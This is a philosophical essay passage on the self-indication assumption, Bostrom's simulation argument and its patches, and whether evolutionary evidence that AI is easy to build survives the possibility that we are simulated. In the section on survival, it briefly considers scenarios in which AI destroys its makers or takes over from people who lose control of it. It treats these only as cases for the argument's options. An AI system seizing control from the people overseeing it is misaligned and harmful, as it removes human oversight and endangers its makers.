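If we count only observers on real planets, SIA favours Non-hard over Hard Intelligence by 10^1000 to 1, because making intelligence ten times as common creates ten times as many observers. The number of simulated people depends instead on computing resources. Once expanding civilizations have claimed almost all of these, further civilizations can only take a share of what others would have used.

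Suppose such civilizations start at random places, as in Olson and Ord's model, and each can eventually fill a region of fixed size. If an average of *x* civilizations could reach any given place, the share of resources that somebody claims is 1 − e^(−x).

| Average number of civilizations that could reach a place | Share of resources claimed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |
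| 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the upper rows, the weight SIA gives a hypothesis still rises almost in proportion to how often intelligence arises. Beyond about ten civilizations per region, the weight barely changes. Xu therefore concludes that SIA favours a product of *p*_develops and *p*_expands high enough to give roughly one expanding civilization per reachable region, but does not strongly favour anything higher. As a result, SIA no longer favours a late filter in unsimulated reality.

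Shulman and Bostrom infer that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. How much rarer depends on how far a civilization can spread. If every star had a planet with life, and every civilization expanded and could claim the resources of 10^20 stars, intelligence could evolve on as few as one planet in 10^19 with almost no loss of observers. Under Hard Intelligence, nearly all resources would still go unclaimed, and with the same figures SIA would count against it by about 10^980 to 1.

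So SIA still rules out the most extreme luck, but it no longer supports the claim that human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. This matters most for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. At odds of one in 10^19, an engineer who reran evolution would expect to need 10^19 planets' worth of it, which would raise Cotra's total from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP. To judge whether evolution was that lucky, an SIA user has to return to the evidence from crows, octopuses and the dates of evolutionary transitions, if someone who may be simulated can trust that evidence.

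### Support for AI that doesn't depend on evolution

Shulman and Bostrom observe that SIA also directly supports the view that AI is feasible, because advanced AI would make it easier to produce very large simulated populations.

Suppose you think there is only a 5 per cent chance that any civilization can build advanced AI, and that AI would make the simulated population a thousand times as large:

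- AI is feasible: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
- AI is not feasible: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

Your confidence that AI is feasible rises to about 98 per cent. Grace's inference also reverses. When the count included only real planets, SIA made AI that could cross interstellar space less likely, because it would have meant fewer civilizations like ours. Including simulated observers makes such AI more likely, at least in the simulators' world, because it could help a civilization gather the resources to simulate people like us.

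The factor of a thousand is a guess, and the true factor might be much smaller. A civilization could fill its computers with emulated brains without designing a mind from scratch. Chalmers would count an emulation as AI, so on his definition the ability to run simulated people implies human-level AI. But if emulation alone could produce nearly as many people, SIA would add little support for AI that engineers design, which is the main subject of the argument from problem difficulty.

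This support comes entirely from the size of the possible populations, so nothing in the fossil record could strengthen or weaken it. It also gives no reason to expect AI soon, because a civilization that took ten million years to build its first AI could go on to simulate almost as many people as one that took a hundred years.

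## What easy AI would add to the simulation argument

Anyone who rejects SIA can ignore the links it creates between AI and simulated observers. But easy AI might still strengthen the simulation argument itself, which relies only on a weak rule about people who can't tell their situations apart. Whether it does depends on where AI enters the formula for the share of people who are simulated.

### Bostrom's formula

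In the version he published in 2003, Bostrom uses three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to technological maturity.
- f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or that contain some individuals with the desire and the resources to run many.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these interested civilizations runs.

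Suppose that an average of H people live in a civilization before it matures. An ancestor simulation replays such a history, so it also contains about H people. For every H unsimulated people there are then f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated ones. H cancels, and the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

If one civilization in a hundred matures (f_P), one mature civilization in a hundred is interested in running simulations (f_I), and each interested one runs a million (N_I), the product is 100. The share of observers who are simulated is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent. When N_I is enormous, this share can be small only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero. These two cases are the first two options of the simulation argument, and the third is that the share is close to 1.

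### The cost of simulating a history

Bostrom argues that N_I would be enormous by comparing the computation needed to simulate a history with the power of future computers. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, so he calculates that all the thinking in human history took roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying his inputs gives about 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, around fifteen times his figures.

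The error makes little difference. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles engineers already understand, might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the corrected upper estimate of operations per history, it could simulate about 67,000 human histories every second.

The surroundings need not add much computation, because simulators could leave out whatever nobody is observing. They could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks. A simulation may have to represent every logic element of a computer, though, because people check the results. Bostrom notes that our machines might eventually take more computation to simulate than our brains, but that is a long way off. The largest AI training runs of 2026 probably take around 10^26 FLOP, so they would add almost nothing to a total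 of 10^37, even if simulating each FLOP took thousands of operations.

All these figures come from physics as we observe it. In *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, Birch objects that the argument requires us to doubt some of our evidence while trusting the rest.

A fast computer is useful to a simulator only if it can run conscious minds, so the simulation argument assumes substrate-independence. Bostrom doesn't need to assume that behaving like a person is enough to make a program conscious. He also allows that chemicals smaller than a synapse may matter a great deal to thought, as long as they affect experience only by influencing the brain's computations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) treats substrate-independence as a question in its own right, since it affects what sort of hardware could be running us.

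### From a share to a credence

Bostrom uses the indifference principle, by which your credence that you are simulated should match the share of people who are simulated.

He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of people have it and you haven't been tested, your credence that you have it should be 30 per cent, even though everyone who has it differs from you in many other ways. He also points out that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone wins.

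The indifference principle is weaker than the principle behind the doomsday argument because it applies only when you don't know which group you belong to. The doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you might have been born at any time in human history, even though you know when you live.

### A bug and two patches

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Kulczycki reported that the formula contains a mathematical error. It uses the same H for every civilization, but those that mature might do so after unusually short histories. Their simulations of those histories would then be small too.

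Suppose only two civilizations ever exist. One stays near our level for a very long time, and a quadrillion people (10^15) live in it before it dies out. The other matures after 10 billion people and runs a thousand simulations of its history. Half of all civilizations have matured, and every mature one runs simulations, so the formula gives a simulated share of 500/501, or 99.8 per cent. The true share is 10 trillion simulated people out of slightly more than a quadrillion people in total, or about 1 per cent, so all three options would be false.

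The first patch adds the assumption that the average population before maturity is not astronomically larger in civilizations that never run many simulations than in those that do. Bostrom and Kulczycki allow it to be up to a million times larger and say they could allow much more. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of more than 10^17 to break the argument. Reaching that total would take about 100 million years at a steady population of 20 billion. In the example above, the populations differ only by a factor of 100,000, and the problem is the small number of simulations. With a trillion simulations instead of a thousand, simulated people would outnumber the rest by 10 million to 1.

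The second patch uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth was to the creation of the first 1 MHz processor. If your rank is one billion, every history that contains such a processor, simulated or not, has exactly one person of your rank, as long as enough people are born in it. A civilization that lingers for millions of years therefore adds only one person in your position, despite its huge population. In the example, two people of your rank are unsimulated and a thousand are simulated, so your chance of being simulated returns to 99.8 per cent.

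Wehr (2017) tried to formalize both patches in predicate logic and reports serious errors in each. He repairs them but finds the results much less impressive, because the original wording depends on vague terms of magnitude. That is a good reason to put numbers into the formula, but we would still need to explain how all three options could be false if mature civilizations can run trillions of simulations.

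Easy AI could produce the kind of imbalance that the patches address. If AI brings some civilizations to maturity within a few generations, while others last a very long time without it, the civilizations that run simulations will have shorter histories than the others. But this imbalance would matter only if it were extreme.

### Why the number of inhabited planets cancels

None of the terms in the formula counts planets. If K planets produce a civilization at our level, the two populations are:

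- Unsimulated people: K × H
- Simulated people: K × H × f_P × f_I × N_I

Changing K changes the number of unsimulated people and the number of civilizations that could run simulations by the same factor. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000 instead of on most, there are far fewer of both. So Hard Intelligence does not by itself weaken the simulation argument, and evidence from crows or octopuses that intelligence evolves easily does not by itself strengthen it. The size of K matters directly only under rules such as SIA, which depend on the total number of observers.

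The cancellation works for averages, which can mislead if there are very few civilizations. Suppose each civilization has an independent one-in-ten chance of maturing and running many simulations. Out of a thousand civilizations, about a hundred will do so, and almost everyone will be simulated. But if unsimulated reality contains only one civilization, there is a nine-in-ten chance that nobody is ever simulated, and your credence that you are simulated should be about 10 per cent. Rarity could therefore count against the simulation hypothesis, but only if the cosmos is of a size at which Hard Intelligence would yield very few civilizations. A much larger cosmos would contain many even under Hard Intelligence, and a much smaller one would almost certainly contain none.

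However, N_I may be slightly larger if intelligence is rare, because a civilization with no neighbours can claim more stars and run more simulations.

How hard intelligence is to evolve might still be evidence of how hard it is to build. Saad (2023) makes this connection in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*. He thinks the bare fact that evolution produced us adds nothing to the more general facts about our origins that people knew before they learned of evolution. But he thinks more specific evolutionary facts suggest that we will be able to engineer human-level intelligence, which supports the simulation argument. He also thinks the absence of visible civilizations takes away some of that support, because it suggests that intelligence is not easy to evolve and so engineers may not manage to build it either.

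Both inferences depend on whether a civilization that already exists can build minds. If it can do so without repeating evolution's search, the difficulty of that search hardly matters.

### What brain emulation already provides

Brain emulation is a way to create artificial minds that doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, because every civilization that could run an ancestor simulation has a working brain to copy. Bostrom assumed something close to this from the start.

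Simulating a history takes more than copying one adult brain, because the simulated people have to be born and grow up. The simulators would need to model how a genome and an upbringing produce a brain. That may be much harder than copying a brain, but they would start from a genome that works.

The simulation argument also does not depend on the most ambitious part of the evolutionary argument, the claim that engineers will build AI before long. Bostrom says his argument works equally well if reaching maturity takes hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than the roughly three centuries Chalmers guessed emulation would take.

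Emulation could need far more detail than Bostrom expected. The highest estimate mentioned earlier for simulating a brain was 10^30 FLOP per second. At that rate, simulating a human history would take about 1.5 × 10^50 FLOP, or roughly five years on the planet-sized computer. A civilization that kept one of these computers running for a million years could still simulate about 200,000 histories.

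The evolutionary argument can therefore help someone who doubts that emulation would work even with this much time and power. A mature civilization could also try to produce intelligence with evolutionary algorithms, since its computer could perform the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor in a tenth of a second. That would succeed only if intelligence was not hard to evolve, so the evidence from biology matters only if emulation would not work.

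### How far credence could move

Suppose you think there is a 0.5 probability that civilizations can build minds on computers and, if they can, a 0.2 probability that enough of them run ancestor simulations for most people to be simulated. You are almost certainly simulated if most people are, and almost certainly not otherwise, so your credence that you are simulated is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the evolutionary argument then persuades you to raise the first probability to 0.9, that credence rises only to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

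The change depends on what you believed about building minds beforehand. The figures below are hypothetical and keep the second probability at 0.2.

| Starting view | Chance that civilizations can build minds | Credence in being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts that computers could ever run minds | 5% → 50% | 1% → 10% |
| Undecided | 50% → 90% | 10% → 18% |
| Already trusts brain emulation | 90% → 92% | 18% → 18.4% |

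The person in the first row has the most to learn, but the evolutionary argument is unlikely to change their view that much. Most people who doubt that a computer could ever run a mind are worried about consciousness, which the argument doesn't address.

A change in the second probability would have a larger effect. If the undecided person came to think there was a 0.8 chance of many ancestor simulations, their credence would rise from 0.10 to 0.40 even if their view of AI stayed the same. Differences of this kind probably explain much of the spread in published figures. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three options, which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third. Harris reports that Chalmers puts the hypothesis at roughly 25 per cent.

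### Whether superintelligence has already happened

Some philosophers have seen a closer connection. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Jesse Prinz (2013) responds to Chalmers's argument for a singularity, a rapid rise in intelligence that occurs when machines design smarter machines, which do the same in turn. Prinz objects that the argument proves too much, because if the reasoning were right, we should infer that a singularity already exists, and in that case we are doomed.

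Prinz's objection, as Chalmers summarizes it, relies on the simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created many more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built superintelligent machines that could threaten them. Prinz doesn't accept this prediction himself because he thinks Chalmers's reasoning is faulty.

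Chalmers has some sympathy for the simulation argument but rejects the inference that if we are simulated, we are doomed. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of universes at once and collect statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, so the great majority of simulations would be unobserved. He thinks the main danger to simulators is that something leaks out of a simulation they observe. They could probably guard against leaks from unobserved ones, so they would have little reason to destroy us.

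This answers the fear that we would be a threat, but not the worry about resources. Bostrom suggests that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power, because it would run enormous computers of its own. If so, simulators might end a simulation as its people approached maturity, and they could automate this without watching anybody. Chalmers could reply that he included this kind of catastrophe among his defeaters.

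Neither side of the exchange shows that we are probably simulated if a singularity is likely. Superintelligent beings might be common but have no interest in simulating people, in which case f_I is near zero and Prinz's induction fails at its first step.

Dainton (2012), in *On singularities and simulations*, also starts from machines that design ever smarter machines. They could create virtual environments far larger and more complex than anything we can devise, and it is possible, or even probable, that we live in one. In *Natural evil*, Dainton describes the creators of artificial worlds as civilizations with much better technology than ours. That broader description fits the formula better, because superintelligence would mainly increase N_I, which is already so large that a further increase barely changes the result. If f_P × f_I is one in 10,000, raising N_I from a million to a trillion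 raises the simulated share from 99 per cent to almost exactly 100.

### Simulated creatures as a by-product of AI

Engineers who used simulated evolution to develop AI would create simulated creatures, since they would probably have to simulate the candidates' brains to test them. If such creatures were conscious, a civilization with no interest in its ancestors could still produce simulated minds. This would make the second option of the simulation argument harder to defend, because a general loss of interest in the past would no longer be enough to prevent simulations.

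If every civilization matured and faithfully reran its own evolution once, up to its own stage, the product in Bostrom's formula would be 1 and half of all people would be simulated. In practice the contribution would probably be much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom favour artificial environments made up of intelligence tests, and we can already tell that we don't live in one. Creatures bred there would not have experiences like ours, so they wouldn't count in the formula.

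Winfield's essay on the energy costs of artificial evolution describes artefacts with human-equivalent abilities as "literally simulations of humans". In that sense, all human-level AI would be simulation. The simulation argument requires a narrower kind of simulation, in which a simulated person lives in a simulated world and can't tell that either is simulated. An AI that proves theorems or runs a warehouse, and knows that it is a program, doesn't add to the number of people you might be.

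### AI as the simulator

A forum post, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, suggests a motive for simulating people like us in particular. A superintelligent AI might want to know what other AIs exist in distant parts of the universe, because they could be enemies or because it hopes to cooperate with them. It can't visit them, so it would simulate many versions of how they might have come about. It would most often simulate the people whose choices affect what an AI turns out to be like.

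The post then treats involvement in AI as evidence for the simulation hypothesis. About 100 billion people have lived, so if we are not simulated, the chance of being among the first thousand who try to influence the arrival of superintelligence is 1 in 100 million. If one simulated person in a hundred were in that position, being one of them would favour that hypothesis by a million to 1.

The post concedes that its account of the motive is shaky and that everyone's life contains something very improbable. One commenter points out that a person called Alex shouldn't draw conclusions from the rarity of the name. A reasonable reply is that influence over the most important event in history, unlike a name, stands out in advance. But people in many fields and movements have believed that they held such a position. Another commenter sees no reason for an AI investigating something to waste effort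 on simulating whole, inefficient human minds.

This argument depends much more on what an AI would want than on how easy it is to build. If AI took a civilization ten thousand years to build, the people who finally built it would be just as interesting to simulate.

### Consciousness

The AI that the evolutionary argument predicts need not be conscious. Saad thinks simulating large societies is clearly feasible, since developers could do it by scaling up existing technology. He puts the probability that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible at only about 60 per cent, assuming technological progress continues for the next century. Even if simulated conscious minds came to outnumber humans, he would expect most large simulations to contain none.

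Easy AI could reduce the number of conscious simulated people. Bostrom discusses simulations in which most of the inhabitants are "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the others don't notice anything suspicious. He doubts that shadow-people would necessarily take less computing power, or that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. But if engineers learned to produce convincing behaviour without consciousness and with little computing power, simulators who wanted to study wars or economies would have less reason to emulate brains. Designing AI from scratch would then support the simulation hypothesis less than emulating brains would.

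### The wish to run simulations

In a reply published in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel 2011), Bostrom says that further progress requires thinking about the motives advanced civilizations would have, and that we should be modest about our ability to work them out. In 2003 he had suggested that ancestor simulations might have negligible scientific value for beings far more intelligent than us. If easy AI soon leads to superintelligence, that possibility makes the argument's second option, that advanced civilizations run few or no ancestor simulations, more likely. Saad warns against assuming that superintelligent systems will make large research simulations unnecessary before such simulations become available.

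Harris argues that fear would deter simulators. Simulated people might build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same. All of these would draw on the finite computers in unsimulated reality, and at some point another simulation would overload them. Beings at a lower level might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulation that tried to create another. A civilization that can't rule out being simulated therefore risks its own existence by running conscious simulations, and Harris concludes that almost no civilization will do so.

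He considers the objection that civilizations often ignore threats to their survival, as we have with climate change and nuclear weapons. He answers that those are collective action problems, in which each country gains by acting badly, whereas each would-be simulator has its own reason to abstain. He also thinks simulators could usually learn what they wanted from shorter simulations without conscious beings. That point would apply to the AI in the forum post.

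Even a very few exceptions would defeat this argument. If one civilization in ten matures, and only one mature civilization in a billion ignores the danger and runs a trillion simulations, the product in the formula is still 100 and 99 per cent of people are simulated. A cautious simulator could also greatly reduce the danger of overload by stopping each simulation before its inhabitants invented powerful computers.

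The fear of running simulations may also undermine itself. If it deters almost every civilization, then almost nobody is simulated, and a civilization that realizes this has little to fear from running them. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with a similar point, that a civilization's inclination to create simulations changes the probability that it is simulated, so the expected value of creating them is unstable.

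Bostrom and Harris also disagree about what we should conclude if we ever run ancestor simulations ourselves. Bostrom thinks this would be strong evidence against the first two options, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated. Harris thinks it would also rule out our living in a simulation whose limits prevent further simulations, which he considers the more likely kind. Building human-level AI would be much weaker evidence for either conclusion, because it wouldn't show that we were willing to simulate our ancestors.

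### Survival

Bostrom thinks the most natural reading of the first option is that civilizations go extinct through some powerful and dangerous technology. His 2003 example was self-replicating nanotechnology. AI is another candidate. If it is easy to build, most civilizations will develop it, perhaps before they know how to control it. Easy AI could therefore lower f_P, even though it also raises the chance that minds can be built.

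Whether it does so depends on what the AI does next, because an AI that destroyed its makers could reach technological maturity without them.

| After a civilization builds AI | Option that becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| The AI causes a collapse and nothing mature follows | First |
| The AI takes over and runs no ancestor simulations | First or second, depending on whether the AI counts as a continuation of the civilization |
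| The AI takes over and simulates its makers' history many times | Third |
| People keep control and ban ancestor simulations | Second |
| People keep control and some of them run many | Third |

Saad estimates that if conscious simulations become feasible, there is about a 25 per cent chance that nobody runs them on a large scale. He attributes about 15 percentage points of this to people losing control to AI systems that choose not to run them, and about 5 to a universal ban. But he counts a simulation of ten thousand minds as large, so the remaining 75 per cent includes outcomes in which nobody simulates whole human histories.

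In the earlier illustration, easy AI raised the chance that minds can be built, from 0.5 to 0.9, and left the chance of many ancestor simulations at 0.2. If the danger from AI lowered the chance of many simulations to 0.11, the credence in being simulated would be 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.10, the same as before easy AI was taken into account.

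## Whether beings who may be simulated can rely on evolutionary evidence

Together, the evolutionary argument and the simulation argument form a chain that seems to undermine itself:

1. The evolutionary record is evidence that human-level AI is easy to build.
2. If AI is easy to build, we are more likely to be simulated.
3. If we are simulated, the record may not be evidence of how intelligence evolved in unsimulated reality.

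Anyone who reasons from evolutionary evidence to the conclusion that they may be simulated seems to lose the evidence they started with. Physicists face a similar problem with some cosmological theories, which imply that most observers are Boltzmann brains that exist only for a moment and have false memories. If such a theory is true, the physicists who believe it have probably never done the experiments they remember. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, argues that the apparent evidence for these theories doesn't support them.

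The evolutionary argument for easy AI would also fail if being simulated made our records of evolution worthless, but whether it does depends on the kind of simulation. If we are simulated, minds like ours can run on a computer, because somebody has already done it. But that wouldn't show that intelligence evolves easily, or that anyone can design a mind without copying a brain.

### Copied and invented histories

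A faithful simulation reproduces the simulators' own past, while an invented one has a history that they made up. No animal left the fossils in a faithful simulation, but they match bones that an animal did leave, so we can still learn from them, as we can from plaster casts in a museum. Fossils in an invented simulation may not match the bones of any real animal, so we can't learn from them in the same way.

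Neither kind of simulation is likely to include evolution itself. Cotra estimates that simulating every animal brain since the first neurons would take 10^41 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times the corrected upper estimate for simulating human history. Simulators interested in people would presumably start with the fossils already in the ground, or add each one when somebody dug there. Carlsmith thinks casual readers miss how much Bostrom's simulations leave out. The stars might be fake, and the simulators might edit the memories of anyone who noticed a fault.

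Even faithful simulators would have to invent some of the fossil record, because our palaeontologists may dig where theirs never did. Living animals are harder to fake. If the simulators run a crow's brain in enough detail to produce its behaviour, then a crow that bends a wire into a hook shows what such a brain can do, wherever the design came from. But the crow's behaviour doesn't show that crows and people evolved intelligence separately. Our evidence for that comes from fossils and genomes, which the simulators could have made up.

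Bostrom's argument concerns ancestor simulations, but Carlsmith doubts that this lets us ignore simulations of invented worlds. He imagines a government that plans to run a billion simulations of squid people and none of humans. You have hands, so you aren't one of the squid people, but you could still be simulated. Another species, such as lions, might have simulated humans whose government announces the same plan, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think this less likely in advance than humans coming first. He finds the result counterintuitive and holds it only as a best guess. If he is right, our simulators could have an evolutionary history very different from the one we observe.

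### How much the evidence weakens

Suppose first that we are certainly not simulated. The chance of finding a record as encouraging as ours is 40 per cent if AI is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard. The record therefore favours easy AI by 4 to 1, and someone who starts with even odds ends up 80 per cent confident that AI is easy.

Now suppose there is an even chance that we live in an invented world, whether AI is easy or hard. In such a world, the chance of a record like ours is 10 per cent in either case:

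- Easy AI: 1/2 × 40% + 1/2 × 10% = 25%
- Hard AI: 1/2 × 10% + 1/2 × 10% = 10%

The ratio falls from 4 to 2.5, so a serious doubt about whether the record is genuine lowers confidence in easy AI by only 9 percentage points, from 80 to 71 per cent. If the chance of an invented world were 90 per cent, the ratio would still be 1.3 and confidence 57 per cent. The support would vanish only if we were certain that we lived in an invented world. Faithful simulations don't weaken the evidence, because a good enough copy of the simulators' history would be as useful as the original.

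The second step of the chain makes things worse, because easy AI may itself make an invented world more likely. Suppose the chance of one is 80 per cent if AI is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard:

- Easy AI: 20% × 40% + 80% × 10% = 16%
- Hard AI: 80% × 10% + 20% × 10% = 10%

The overall chance of an invented world is still one half, but the likelihood ratio is now 1.6 and confidence that AI is easy is 62 per cent. If AI is easy, we would expect unsimulated reality to contain an encouraging evolutionary record, but we would probably be in a simulation and unable to observe it.

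These results also depend on how often simulators would invent a record like ours. The table shows the final confidence in easy AI for three possibilities.

| Chance of a record like ours in an invented world | Invented world 50% likely either way | Invented world 80% likely if AI is easy, 20% if hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 52% |
| 10% | 71% | 62% |
| 40% | 62% | 71% |

In the bottom row, simulators often produce encouraging records, so seeing one is a sign that we are simulated and, when easy AI makes simulation likelier, that AI is easy. Simulators rarely produce such records in the top row, where seeing one is therefore a sign that we are not in an invented world. This counts against easy AI and almost cancels the record's direct support for it. If the 80 and 20 per cent were 95 and 5 per cent, the record in the top row would favour hard AI by about 3 to 1, and the chain would refute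 itself.

That requires a very close link between easy AI and invented worlds, and brain emulation weakens the link. In the earlier example, the evolutionary argument raised the undecided person's credence in being simulated only from 10 to 18 per cent. If we assume that the chance of being simulated is 18 per cent if AI is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard, and that every simulation is an invented world with a 10 per cent chance of a record like ours, confidence in easy AI is 78 per cent, only 2 points lower than it would be without any worry about simulation.

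### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) finds a similar tension in the simulation argument. Bostrom first relies on physics to estimate how powerful computers could become, then applies the indifference principle, which is reasonable only if nothing in our evidence indicates whether we are simulated. But we seem to have evidence that we are physical human beings with two real hands. Birch asks how our observations can establish the limits of computing in a world we may never have seen if they are too poor to establish that we are physical human beings.

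Bostrom could accept that we have good evidence that we are physical humans. One of his three options would still have to be true, but our credence that we are simulated would no longer have to match the share of people who are simulated.

Bostrom could instead give up the evidence about computing. He would then have to add a fourth option, that we are simulated in a world where computers are weaker than they seem to us and simulated people may be rare. Birch adapts Bostrom's DNA example to this case. In Birch's version, you hear that 60 per cent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It is then no longer obvious that your credence in being a carrier should be at least 60 per cent.

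Bostrom could instead argue that we know more about computing than about our own bodies. For example, a simulated computer might seem to set a minimum for the power of the real computer that runs it. Birch replies that simulators could make powerful computers appear to exist just by giving one person the right experiences. A simulated person can be sure only that at least one civilization could run at least one simulation.

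Birch does accept selective scepticism in one unusual case, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a brain in a vat has exactly your experiences. You may not know which of the two you are, but you can still trust what you have learned about the world, because you both live in it and have the same evidence about it. But if you know that the brain sees bananas in a different colour, you lose your evidence about their colour.

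The same reasoning applies to fossils. If simulations are faithful to the world outside them, people inside and outside see matching fossils, and you can use the fossils as evidence without knowing whether you are simulated. If simulators invent the world they simulate, the fossils may differ, so doubt about whether you are simulated gives you reason to doubt the fossils too. Birch sees no reason to assume that simulators would be honest even about physics. They would probably find it easier to deceive us about evolution, because false fossils only have to look right, while a false law of physics has to work in every experiment.

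Carlsmith distinguishes Birch's complaint from the objection that the simulation argument undermines itself. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that mature civilizations have the computing power Bostrom describes, and that if they do, you have a one-in-three chance of being simulated. Even if you are certain to be simulated in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, your confidence in Bostrom's figures given that you are simulated is 0.33/0.34, or about 97 per cent, which is strangely high for a claim about a world you would never have observed.

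Carlsmith's solution is to drop the claims about computing. He thinks that, whatever you believe about computers, you can't be confident both that most people with experiences like yours are simulated and that you are not. Suppose you gave the first claim a probability of 20 per cent but were practically certain that you aren't simulated. You could raise your credence in being simulated to about 20 per cent, or lower your probability for the first claim to almost zero. He thinks lowering it just to avoid the conclusion looks dogmatic, but he doesn't know which adjustment is right.

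His version therefore leaves the second step of the chain open. Someone who learns that AI is easy may become more confident that they are simulated, or may conclude that civilizations rarely simulate people like us.

### Which beliefs would remain true

Bostrom and Chalmers think the simulation hypothesis threatens fewer of our beliefs than Birch suggests. Chalmers thinks "I have hands" can be true in a simulation, because the word "hands" there refers to simulated hands. Bostrom says that if most people like us are simulated, we should distrust our senses only about a narrow set of facts concerning how we are physically implemented.

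Chalmers says that you can suspect you are in a simulation without doubting your memory or background knowledge. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, agrees that you can, but asks why you would trust memories that you think are "under the control of hidden agents with unknown motives".

Chalmers's view protects beliefs about our surroundings better than beliefs about the distant past. Thomas (2024) notes in *Simulation Expectation* that Chalmers accepts that a simulated person could more easily be wrong about the world beyond their immediate environment. A simulated person may therefore be right that crows make tools even if they are wrong that crows and people last shared an ancestor 300 million years ago.

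In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz isn't convinced by Chalmers's view but considers what would follow from it. In a simulation of the kind Chalmers describes, we could fairly reliably reach positive conclusions, such as that there are trees, but not negative ones, such as that there is no further layer of reality. Schwarz concedes that an argument for the simulation hypothesis doesn't undermine itself if all its evidence is positive.

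Some of the evolutionary evidence, such as the abilities of living animals, fits this description. But the evolutionary argument also depends on the claim that evolution had no help. Chalmers made that a condition of his premises, and it would be false if a simulator had designed our brains. His defence of ordinary beliefs therefore doesn't cover this part of his argument for AI.

Most of what engineers have learned by building AI holds even if we are simulated. A language model that writes working software still does so in our world, and we can use its success to forecast what our engineers will do next. The forecast could fail if the simulators intervene, but it doesn't depend on whether their ancestors left fossils like ours.

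### Expected numbers in place of a high ratio

Thomas revises the simulation argument so that it uses our evidence only where that evidence would be reliable. The usual version requires that simulated people actually outnumber unsimulated ones by a large margin. Thomas agrees with critics like Birch that this is hard to support, because a simulated person has no experience of unsimulated reality. He instead asks what ratio of simulated to unsimulated people you should expect if you suppose that you are not simulated. On that supposition, the fossils and computers you observe are what they appear to be.

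To find the expected ratio, you multiply each possible ratio by its probability and add up the results. In Thomas's example, if you are not simulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that there are no simulated people like you, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, although the true ratio is probably zero. The possibilities then have these relative weights:

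- You are unsimulated and there are no simulated people: 9
- You are unsimulated and the ratio is 100 to 1: 1
- You are simulated and the ratio is 100 to 1: 100

The third weight is 100 times the second because, in a world with that ratio, you are 100 times as likely to be one of the simulated people. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, the same as the expected ratio. They could be higher, since you might be simulated in some other way.

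This version doesn't refute itself, because you use the evolutionary record only to work out what would follow if you were unsimulated, much as a mathematician assumes something in order to disprove it. You don't have to keep trusting the record once you conclude that you are probably simulated.

It also makes easy AI less important. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, the expected ratio is about a million to one. Evidence that doubled this chance could hardly make you more confident that you were simulated.

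Carlsmith worries that an earlier version of the argument proves too much. He imagines a world where running simulations seems almost impossible, everyone abhors the idea and an asteroid is about to hit. Excellent forecasters, who assume they are not simulated, still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will run a billion billion ancestor simulations. The expected ratio is then a billion, so by Thomas's reasoning the forecasters are almost certainly simulated. Carlsmith replies that they reached their figure without considering the simulation argument, so you can lower it.

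### Finding simulations in our own world

Thomas disputes Bostrom's view that running ancestor simulations ourselves would be strong evidence that we are simulated. He imagines finding a secret laboratory that runs quadrillions of simulated worlds. The discovery raises your odds of being simulated only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to find such a laboratory.

Simulated beings may be less likely than unsimulated ones to run simulations. Following the philosopher Peter Lewis, Thomas considers an unsimulated world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. That makes 10,100 simulated worlds, of which only 100 contain simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations and you know this arrangement, the odds that you are simulated start at 10,100 to 1. Finding simulations in your own world reduces them to 100 to 1.

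Evidence that AI is easy in our world may suggest that an unsimulated civilization like ours would run many simulations, but it raises our odds of being simulated only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to find such evidence.

The evolutionary record shows how this can work in either direction. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard if we are unsimulated, and that only civilizations that find AI easy run simulations. With the earlier figures, the average chance of a record like ours is then 25 per cent if we are unsimulated.

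- If their simulations are faithful, simulated people have a 40 per cent chance of seeing such a record. Seeing one multiplies the odds that we are simulated by 40/25, or 1.6.
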